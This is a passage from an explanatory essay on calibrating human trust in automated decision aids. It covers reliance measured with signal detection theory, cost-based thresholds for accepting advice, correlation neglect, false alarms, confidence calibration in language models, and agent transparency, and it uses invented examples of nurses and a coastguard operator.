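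Their scheme does not specify what the operator wants the machine to do, and trustworthiness depends on that as well. Wood, the philosopher who proposed that people act as handlers of AI systems, draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use words for trust to mean that someone is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A targeting system might hit vehicles very reliably but take no account of civilians nearby. An army fighting another army might trust it, while a peacekeeping force might not trust the same system. Wood concludes that it is a mistake to rate systems on a single scale of trustworthiness. A trustworthiness rating for a risk score likewise has to specify which patients and which danger it covers.

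Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust when it falls short. Trust can be about right on average and still be of little use, so they add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a nurse uses software that is right for 95% of infections and 60% of bleeds, but she expects it to be right about 80% of the time for both. She will trust it too much for bleeding and too little for infection. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A nurse whose trust has high functional specificity judges the infection score and the bleeding score separately. If it also has high temporal specificity, her trust drops when she sees that the last blood pressure reading is four hours old.

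Trust also depends on past reliance, so an early impression can persist. An operator who never uses a machine learns little about it, so her low opinion has no chance to improve. The strength of this effect depends on the kind of help. The nurse can ignore a risk score and still see later whether it was right, but she cannot watch a pump regulate a dose unless she lets it do so. Lee and See suggest that the effect of past reliance on trust is one reason two operators with slightly different initial opinions can end up with opposite habits, one leaving everything to the automation and the other doing everything by hand.

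### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual terms for two ways people go wrong with automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped, and they thought false alarms commonly caused it. In a single decision, misuse means relying on the machine when it is wrong, and disuse means refusing to rely on it when it is right. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

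Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for the practice, by designers and managers, of automating a job without regard to how this affects the people who still work in it. They argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. This matters for the overloaded nurse. If one of her low-scoring patients is bleeding, she has misused the software, even though she never overrated it. Correcting her opinion of it would not help the patient, but adding another nurse to the shift might.

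### How researchers measure reliance

When people can switch automation on and off, researchers can record how long it stays on, as Ranes and colleagues did. With a decision aid, they need to know whether the advice changed people's answers. In a common design, people answer alone, see the advice, then answer again. If the data include no first answer, researchers can still estimate acceptance from a comparison group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses several datasets, divides the change that advice produced by the largest change it could have produced. If 40% of people choose the right option alone and 70% do so after correct advice, the advice produced an increase of 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the acceptance rate is one half.

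Acceptance has to be counted separately for correct and incorrect advice. A hit is accepting correct advice, and a correct rejection is rejecting incorrect advice. In an invented example, software scores 100 patients as low risk, although they look unwell to a nurse. The scores in effect advise the nurse to wait rather than call the doctor, and waiting is right for 75 of the patients. A nurse who accepts every score makes 75 correct choices, all of them hits, but fails to call the doctor for the other 25 patients.

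Now suppose that Nurse A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.50. On average, she accepts 67.5 of the 75 correct scores (90%) and rejects 12.5 of the 25 incorrect ones (50%). Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice means making the right choice, so she gets 80 right, five more than the software would alone.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, divides this performance into sensitivity and bias. Imagine that each score, set beside the patient's appearance, leaves the nurse with an impression of how sound the score is. Correct scores tend to leave a better impression than incorrect ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who accepts correct and incorrect advice equally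 often. Bias, written *c*, describes where the nurse sets her threshold for accepting. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the rate of accepting incorrect advice (one minus the correct-rejection rate), then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For Nurse A, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.50) is 0, so her sensitivity is about 1.28 and her bias is about −0.64. The minus sign means that she leans towards agreeing.

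Nurse A's bias towards agreeing helps her because the software is right three times out of four, so accepting is the better choice when she is unsure. With the same sensitivity and no bias, she would accept about 74% of the correct scores and reject about 74% of the incorrect ones. She would then make 74 correct choices, slightly fewer than if she accepted every score. The best threshold for her sensitivity is a little more lenient than her current one and would give her 80.3 correct choices.

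Accuracy alone can also make different operators look the same. Nurse B has a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate of 0.80.

| Per 100 low scores | Accepts everything | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| Waits when she should call | 25 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Calls when she could wait | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| Bias | none measurable | −0.64 | 0 |

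Both nurses get 80 right, but Nurse A misses more than twice as many deteriorating patients. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a shift in how much evidence people demand, and reports that expertise did not protect people from such a shift.

The figures are hard to obtain because operators have to receive enough wrong advice. With 25 incorrect scores, a correct-rejection rate of 0.50 has a margin of error of plus or minus about 20 percentage points. If an operator rejects all or none of them, *z* becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work and describes the usual correction, which is to add half a case to each count before calculating the rate.

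### When to accept advice

Which nurse is better depends on the costs of their mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, given everything the operator knows, including what she has seen for herself. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly accepting and *R* the cost of wrongly rejecting, each measured as the extra harm compared with choosing correctly. If she accepts, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If she rejects, her expected cost is *pR*. Accepting is better when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which rearranges to

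*p* / (1 − *p*) > *A* / *R*.

The left side is the odds that the advice is right, so she should accept when those odds exceed the harm of wrongly accepting divided by the harm of wrongly rejecting. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should accept whenever the advice is more likely right than wrong. If wrongly accepting is ten times worse, she needs odds of more than ten to one, or a probability above about 91%.

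Suppose the nurse believes that a low score is right three times out of four, and has nothing else to go on. She should accept it only if wrongly waiting would be less than three times as bad as calling the doctor needlessly. For a patient whose heart rhythm a technician is watching continuously, wrongly waiting might be only twice as bad, since someone would soon notice the trouble, so she should accept the score. For the man who may be bleeding, it might be ten times as bad, so she should reject the score, even though she trusts the software equally in both cases. If the software instead advises her to call the doctor, following the advice can be worthwhile even when it is probably wrong, because a needless call wastes the doctor's time but a missed emergency may kill the patient.

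An observer who saw only her choices might conclude that she trusted the software with one patient and distrusted it with the other, which shows why trust is hard to infer from behaviour. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and habitual suspicion as one too strict. By that standard, a nurse who wrongly accepts a score at odds of fifty to one has been unlucky. Counting her wrong acceptances still matters, because a run of them suggests that her odds were worse than fifty to one.

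Suppose a needless call carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong decision to wait carries a penalty of 10. Across the 100 patients, accepting every score gives a total penalty of 250, while Nurse A's mistakes total 132.5 and Nurse B's total 65. Rejecting every score gives only 75, so with these penalties Nurse A does worse using the software than she would by calling the doctor every time. She could reduce her total to about 61 without better judgement, by keeping the same sensitivity and moving her threshold to the best place, but she would then call the doctor about 70 times, 46 of them needlessly. With one doctor for several wards, the penalty for each extra call would soon rise above 1, and the calculation would have to include the patients he was leaving.

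### Advice that repeats what the operator knows

The rule requires a single probability that combines the machine's advice with the operator's own evidence, which is difficult to work out when both come from the same facts. Suppose a nurse has only a patient's steady pulse to go on, and rightly takes it to mean odds of four to one that he is stable. The software, using the same pulse, also gives four to one. If these were independent pieces of evidence, she could multiply them and get sixteen to one. They are not independent, because a beta-blocker affecting his pulse would mislead both her and the software, so the odds are still four to one. If waiting wrongly is ten times worse than calling for help needlessly, she should call at four to one, but she would wait if she had double counted the pulse and got sixteen to one.

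On 30 November 2026, MIT publicised a study of this error, which researchers call correlation neglect. The press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, presents as a key finding that an AI can make a person less accurate if the person doesn't realise it is repeating something they already know. In the paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, this result comes from a mathematical model. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) then fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, and the results were rather different.

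In the model, a person and an AI each have some evidence about a question with two possible answers. Each adds up their evidence as log-odds, a scale on which independent evidence can be summed. The person then combines the two totals. The result depends on how capable the AI is, how much of its evidence the person already has, how much the person corrects for that overlap, and how much weight they put on the AI. Kong and colleagues call this weight trust, but they infer it from people's answers, so it is closer to what Lee and See call reliance.

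Someone who correctly weights the AI and allows for the overlap between its evidence and their own would never do worse with the AI than without it. Someone who ignores the overlap completely can do worse if the AI is weak and the share of its evidence they already have exceeds 1 − *w*/2, where *w* is the weight on the AI (1 being full weight). At full weight, they must already have more than half of the AI's evidence. Putting numbers into the paper's formula suggests that the loss in accuracy is usually small. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone, an AI is right 65% of the time, and the person already has 90% of the AI's evidence. If the person gives the AI full weight, the pair is right about 75% of the time. Under the paper's theorem, the pair can do worse than the person or worse than the AI, but not worse than both, although the press release describes the pair as doing worse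 than either would alone.

In the model, an exact echo, where the AI repeats all of the person's evidence and adds nothing, doesn't reduce accuracy, because everything counts double and the balance stays the same. Accuracy falls when the AI repeats only part of the evidence, so that this part outweighs the rest. An exact echo does make people too confident. This does no harm in the model, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but on the ward it can take the nurse past a ten-to-one threshold.

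The data came from ChatBench, an experiment by Serina Chang and colleagues in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both models from 2024. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 cases, from 315 workers, in which they could match an answer given alone with one given after a definite recommendation from the AI. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% after the recommendation. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

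The main problem in ChatBench was disuse, meaning that the workers relied on the AI too little. They gave it slightly over a quarter of the ideal weight (0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.246 to 0.322). They made some allowance for the overlap, but the data could not show how much. The overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the weight these workers used, the model predicts that neglecting the overlap causes harm only when the overlap exceeds about 86%, so ChatBench gives no example of that harm.

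When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker ended up with GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the real workers. The researchers think this is because the rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's average accuracy on the question, whereas the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

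Better evidence of neglect among experts comes from radiologists. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. The researchers thought that, unless these errors could be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to both. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, also suggested in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy training the AI to focus on information that people are not already using. A score that drew on laboratory results the nurse hadn't seen might help her more than a somewhat more accurate one based on the pulse she had just taken.

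### Whether designers should aim for trust

How much staff say they trust a machine may be a poor guide to how much they will use it, although organisations often ask about trust and treat a low answer as something to fix. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so more trusting people did not necessarily depend more on the automation. In the experiment with military aviators, neither a general tendency to trust technology nor trust in the particular automation predicted how much they used it, but with 17 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* describes an X-ray screening task in which participants received advice from an automated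 aid and from what they believed was another person. They made little use of either, and by the later part of the task, there was no significant relation between which adviser they trusted more and which they followed.

The other objection is that successfully raising trust can do harm. Lee and See describe research in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures, and studies in which photographs and layout changed how credible people found websites. None of these features makes advice more likely to be right. A hospital could probably raise its nurses' trust in the risk score by redesigning the screen, but the nurses would then accept more incorrect scores as well as more correct ones. In signal detection terms, the redesign would shift their bias without changing their sensitivity.

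Lee and See respond to the worry about misuse by arguing that designers should aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. This fits a 1993 finding they cite, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. The highly trusting people may have been better at adjusting their trust, but Lee and See offer this only as a possibility that deserves more study.

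The reply is less successful against the weak link between trust and behaviour. If operators' attitudes hardly affect what they do, calibrating those attitudes will make little difference. However, the correlations may understate the link. People use rating scales differently, so one nurse's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6. Participants in a laboratory also have little to lose, so they are not really vulnerable in the way Lee and See's definition of trust requires. Following the same people over time gives a stronger result. In a 1994 study by Lee and Neville Moray, a model of changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. Trust may therefore explain changes in an operator's reliance better than it explains differences between operators.

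Calibration is also hard to measure. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust along the diagonal, but a rating of 5 out of 7 and an accuracy of 75% have no common unit. A single rating of the whole system also can't measure resolution or specificity. Kong and colleagues add a theoretical complication, since in their model someone who double-counts a weak AI's evidence does better by giving it less than full weight. The press release therefore suggests warning people about the AI in such situations. The ChatBench workers needed the opposite advice, at least with GPT-4o, so a designer would have to know which situation applied before advising users.

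It seems better to base the target on reliance, meaning how often operators accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, and to state the consequences of each kind of mistake. Questionnaires can then help explain why operators miss the target. Nurses who report low trust and reject correct scores may need to see the software's record, but if they report low trust and still accept incorrect scores, staffing is a more likely cause.

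A target of this kind can also change which machine a hospital should buy. Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be preferable because operators understand it better. Suppose a complicated score is right 85% of the time, and nurses accept 95% of its correct advice but reject only 20% of its errors. They would make the correct choice in about 84 cases out of 100, one fewer than if they accepted all its advice. Now suppose a simpler score is right only 72% of the time, but its errors are easy to recognise, and nurses accept 90% of its correct advice and reject 80% of its errors. They would make the correct choice in about 87 cases out of 100.

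## Reliability and stated confidence

A nurse looking at a single score from the software could use three different figures. The software's average reliability is how often its scores are right over a particular set of cases, for example 85% of the time. Its reliability in the present conditions is how often its scores are right for patients like this one, with readings this old. Its stated confidence is its estimate of the probability that this score is right.

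Average reliability is misleading when errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose the software is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, or 95%, and 100 of the 1,000 take beta-blockers. If it is right about 68 of those 100 and 882 of the other 900, its reliability is 68% for patients on beta-blockers and 98% for the rest.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested AI models that search documents and found large differences in accuracy between types of question. Models from six companies answered 41 questions about an invented archive of financial papers. With only the relevant papers in the folder, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85% correctly. When Sánchez added the rest of the archive, it answered 68% correctly, ranging from 92% on questions that needed two linked look-ups to 38% on those that needed five. Only seven questions needed five, so the 38%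 is imprecise, but most of the other models also did much worse on them.

An average also depends on how many easy cases the testers include. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) examined the FAA's Conflict Probe, software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. One set of tests had included every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. Controllers gain little from software that correctly ignores two aircraft 24 miles apart, but when Rein and colleagues counted all the harmless pairs it had correctly ignored, its accuracy rose from less than 39% to more than 72%.

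### Rare emergencies and false alarms

Easy cases also dominate when emergencies are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of emergencies and sounds falsely in 5% of normal cases, and 1 case in 200 is an emergency. In 20,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Emergency | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 995 | 1,090 |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 18,905 | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

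Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms are true, or about 9%. In general, if *b* is the proportion of cases that are emergencies, *h* the proportion of emergencies that the alarm catches, and *f* the proportion of normal cases in which it sounds, then

share of alarms that are true = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

Catching every emergency would barely improve this share, because the 995 false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be true, the designers would have to reduce *f* from 5% to about 0.5%. They could do this by raising the alarm's threshold, but under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, it would catch only about 76 of the 100 emergencies.

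This alarm is right 95% of the time overall, while a broken alarm that never sounded would be right 99.5% of the time. The working alarm is still useful because the probability of an emergency rises from 0.5% to about 9% when it sounds, and falls to about 1 in 3,800 when it does not. There are about ten and a half false alarms for every true one, so responding is worthwhile if ignoring an emergency would be more than ten and a half times as bad as responding to a false alarm. That is almost certainly true if responding means a short walk down the ward, but it may not be true if it means waking the doctor.

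Researchers usually make emergencies much more common in experiments than in real work so that they can collect enough data. Rein and colleagues list a visual search aid with the same 95% and 5% rates, but 66% of its alarms were true. The formula implies that about one case in eleven was a target. Participants would have found that alarm far more believable than a nurse would find the one on her ward.

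The calculation is easier with counts than with percentages. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 1998 study in which Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts. A hospital could therefore train nurses with a table like the one above. The benefit might be modest, because in Schuler's own research, people who received such information adjusted to an alarm only slightly faster than people who learned from experience.

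### How operators respond to false alarms and misses

Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people worked on one task while an imperfect aid helped them with another. When the share of true alarms was 10 percentage points higher, people acted on alarms without checking about 7 points more often. When the aid was silent, they checked less often if its silence was a better sign that all was well. Checking became less common as the aid improved, and people became more likely to follow an alarm than to check it when about 70% of alarms were true, although the data on checking alarms came from only three articles.

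Schuler describes four experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to check alarms, some ignored nearly all of them, but only in conditions where half or fewer were true. This "cry-wolf effect" was much smaller when participants could check, even if checking took extra effort, but a heavier workload on their other task led them to ignore alarms again. If only 9% of alarms are true, a nurse who behaved like these participants would check nearly all of them, provided she had time, but a nurse with eleven other patients is in much the same position as the participants with the heavier workload.

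False alarms should make people doubt an aid's alarms, and misses should make them doubt its silence. Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with two aids that were each right 60% of the time. The aid that made only misses mainly affected how people responded to silence. The aid that made only false alarms affected how people responded to both alarms and silence, and people using it did worse on their other task than people with no aid. One possible reason is that false alarms are harder to overlook than misses.

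Other experiments suggest that misses can be worse than false alarms. In a study that Schuler cites, participants followed alarms about a quarter less often when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. The rate at which they left silences unchecked fell by a similar amount when the accuracy of silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. Wickens and Angela Colcombe found that student pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. The evidence does not establish that false alarms are generally worse for operators, and on a ward the harm a missed emergency can do is a strong reason to accept many false alarms.

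### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid has to be before people do better with it than without it. They gathered 35 comparisons from earlier experiments and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

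Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, some of them new, and used the size of each effect instead of whether it was statistically significant. They estimated the crossing point at 65%, but with a much wider interval, from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from one research group using similar tasks.

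The threshold is therefore a rough guide and does not suit every aid. Both reviews included only experiments in which people could see all the information the aid used, so their results may not apply to an aid that uses information people cannot see. The threshold also applies to overall accuracy, so the ward alarm is well above it at 95%, even though 91% of its alarms are false.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) noted that people may keep relying on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

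The experiment by Ranes and colleagues with 17 military aviators also suggests that operators can be insensitive to reliability. Each aviator completed two five-minute trials with automation set to 70% reliability and two with it set to 90%, and used it at similar rates in both. The researchers suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough to someone managing four tasks. Task scores were about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on, but the aviators did not report a lower workload, perhaps because they kept monitoring it.

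Five minutes is a short time to learn how reliable an automated system is. The researchers also varied reliability by changing the automation's speed and accuracy, so the difference may not have been obvious. The sample was small as well. Schuler describes longer experiments in which people who classified ships with an automated aid did adjust to its reliability, but slowly. When reliability moved between 55% and 95%, they reduced their use of the aid after a fall more than they increased it after a rise.

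### Confidence labels

If operators are slow to learn an aid's average reliability, it might help to show them its confidence in each case. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this together with transparency. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel consumption and risk of being noticed, allowing for conditions such as rain and each factor's importance on that mission. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

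On half of the missions, transparency was low, and the display showed only how much importance the Recommender gave each factor. On the other half, the display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, the conditions it had allowed for and the results it predicted, so participants could see if it had failed to account for the rain or miscalculated its effect. For 67 of the participants, each proposal also carried a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

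With high transparency, participants accepted more of the correct proposals, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. They also trusted the Recommender more and found it more usable. But they did not reject more of the incorrect proposals, even though the mistakes were on the screen. They became better at telling correct proposals from incorrect ones, though also more biased towards agreeing.

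The labels had no overall effect on any of these measures, but participants did pay attention to them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, took longer and reported more workload. The labels changed participants' bias from one mission to the next but did not reliably change their sensitivity. The labels had much the same effect at both levels of transparency, although the researchers had thought that a low-confidence label might prompt people to look for a mistake in the more transparent display.

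Participants probably had little to gain from the labels, which were about equally common. Someone with no other information should accept advice whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time, so the labels would not change their decisions. Someone with independent evidence could benefit by requiring stronger evidence to reject "highly confident" advice than to reject "somewhat confident" advice. For a person with the sensitivity of Nurse A in the earlier example, doing this perfectly would raise accuracy from about 80% to about 83%. Real participants would gain less, and an experiment of this size could easily miss the difference.

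*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) found a clear benefit from showing pilots a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and deal with icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its confidence, continually updated. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and was more likely to reverse an initial response that was not working.

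Tatasciore and colleagues point out an important difference between the two experiments. In the icing study, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, but low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Low confidence was therefore a good reason to do the opposite. If there were only two options and both levels of confidence were equally common, a pilot who always accepted the advice would be right 57% of the time, and one who rejected only the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time. Some pilots did reject all the low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

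The pilots were flying an aircraft while they judged the ice, whereas the students had only one task. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which distinguish a probable problem from a possible one, have helped people who had a second task. Experiments with a single task have found no benefit from confidence given as a percentage or as odds. Confidence labels therefore seem most likely to help when operators have little time to check and the confidence sometimes drops low enough to change what they should do.

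### Confidence expressed by language models

A machine's confidence is calibrated if the machine is right as often as its stated figures imply, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To help users decide which answers to doubt, its confidence must also tend to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Software that is right 75% of the time and states 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help users make that decision.

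Language models can express confidence in words or numbers when asked. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most released in 2024 and 2025, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Their stated confidence was too high on hard logic problems and too low on easier science and reading questions, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

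One of the tests kept the type of question the same and varied only its difficulty. The models received a person's sex and current age, guessed the person's age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from official US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Confidence rose as the question got easier, but by much less than the true probability did. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test than the others.

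*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90% confidence, but only 0.09 if given with 30%. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the average score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute for each question.

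The paper emphasises that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That comparison shows very little, because its Brier score matched that of the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five poor scores are more informative, because some of those models had reasonable accuracy and still scored worse than they would have by guessing and stating their confidence honestly.

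Errors in stated confidence are much larger on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Part of the gap may come from the selection, since choosing conjectures with high estimates favors those whose estimates are too high.

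Even so, the estimates were informative. When a conjecture the model had settled was compared with one it had not, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, but only five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the model would succeed.

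Someone who chooses between two models by their stated confidence can also end up with the less reliable one. Sánchez gave several models a short quiz on reading charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98 out of 100 and was right 84% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 stated an average of 89 and was right 97% of the time.

The problem may lie partly in how models express their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the activity behind the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal considerably improved its calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training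 method that derives confidence targets from a model's repeated attempts at a question, and reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks.

A hospital could also correct the confidence figures without changing the model. If its records showed that an assistant was right 70% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, the screen could show 70% instead. The correction would hold only for cases like those in the records. If most of those cases were routine, the corrected figure would probably still be too high for an unusual patient.

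## What transparency shows the operator, and whether it helps

If the nurse's screen displays a low score with 70% confidence, she can't tell whether the software took account of the patient's beta-blocker or used a blood pressure reading from four hours ago, even if the confidence figure is well corrected. A more transparent screen would show her these things. Transparency means showing the operator the machine's state, aims, reasons and forecasts during the work. Designers hope that it will help operators accept more of a machine's correct advice and reject more of its mistakes. In experiments it has often done so, but sometimes it has made no difference or made matters worse.

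### Seeing into a machine and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses, which *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls "seeing into" and "seeing through". Operators see into a machine when a display shows its goals, activities and inner workings. They see through a machine when it fits the task so well that they stop noticing it and seem to deal directly with the work. For instance, someone using a good remote-controlled arm focuses on the object in its grip and forgets the motors. Researchers who study operators normally use "transparency" to mean seeing into the machine.

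It can be better for a machine to work unnoticed than to show its reasoning. Skraaning and his two colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver on an icy bend has no time to read an explanation and no use for one. This approach works as long as the operator never has to step in. For machines too complex to show in full, they suggest a "translucent" design that gives operators a simplified rationale, but they had not found an established method for producing one.

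### Three levels on one screen

In 2014, Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues published the best-known framework for machine transparency, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. An "agent" here is a robot or program that observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal. The model sets out what the agent should display to support each of the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes what each level covers. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 adds its reasons, including the constraints it is working under. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

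In an invented example, a coastguard operator has to send one of two uncrewed boats to look for a missing swimmer. Both boats travel at 20 km/h in still water. A decision aid recommends Boat A, and a fully transparent screen might look like this:

| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1. State, aims and plans | Aim: reach the search area as soon as possible. Recommendation: send Boat A. Boat A is 5 km away and Boat B is 4 km away. Both are ready. |
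| 2. Reasons | Boat B is closer but would travel against a current of 8 km/h. Boat A's route is sheltered. Current last measured at 14:00. |
| 3. Forecasts and uncertainty | Boat A arrives in 15 minutes (range 14 to 16). Boat B arrives in 20 minutes (range 12 to 24, depending on the current). |

With only the first row, the operator would see the aid choosing the more distant boat and might take this for a mistake. The second row gives her the reason. It also lets her catch a real mistake if she knows that the tide has turned since 14:00 and the water is now still, in which case Boat B would arrive in 12 minutes, three minutes before Boat A. The third row shows how much the choice depends on the current, even if she hasn't thought about the tide. But she has to read a dozen or so figures while somebody is in the water.

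The levels correspond fairly well to what operators ask for. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, reports that the psychologist Earl Wiener observed airline crews when automated flight controls were new. He found that pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into their present situation, and what the automation would do next. The SAT model covers all of these except how the situation arose. The coastguard operator might want to know that too, if the recommendation had switched from Boat B to Boat A a minute earlier.

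The model defines the kinds of information to provide, but not the specific items or how to present them. Skraaning and his colleagues found that designers had interpreted it inconsistently, sometimes putting the same content at different levels. Two experiments on "level 2 transparency" may therefore have tested quite different screens.

### Machines that keep track of the operator

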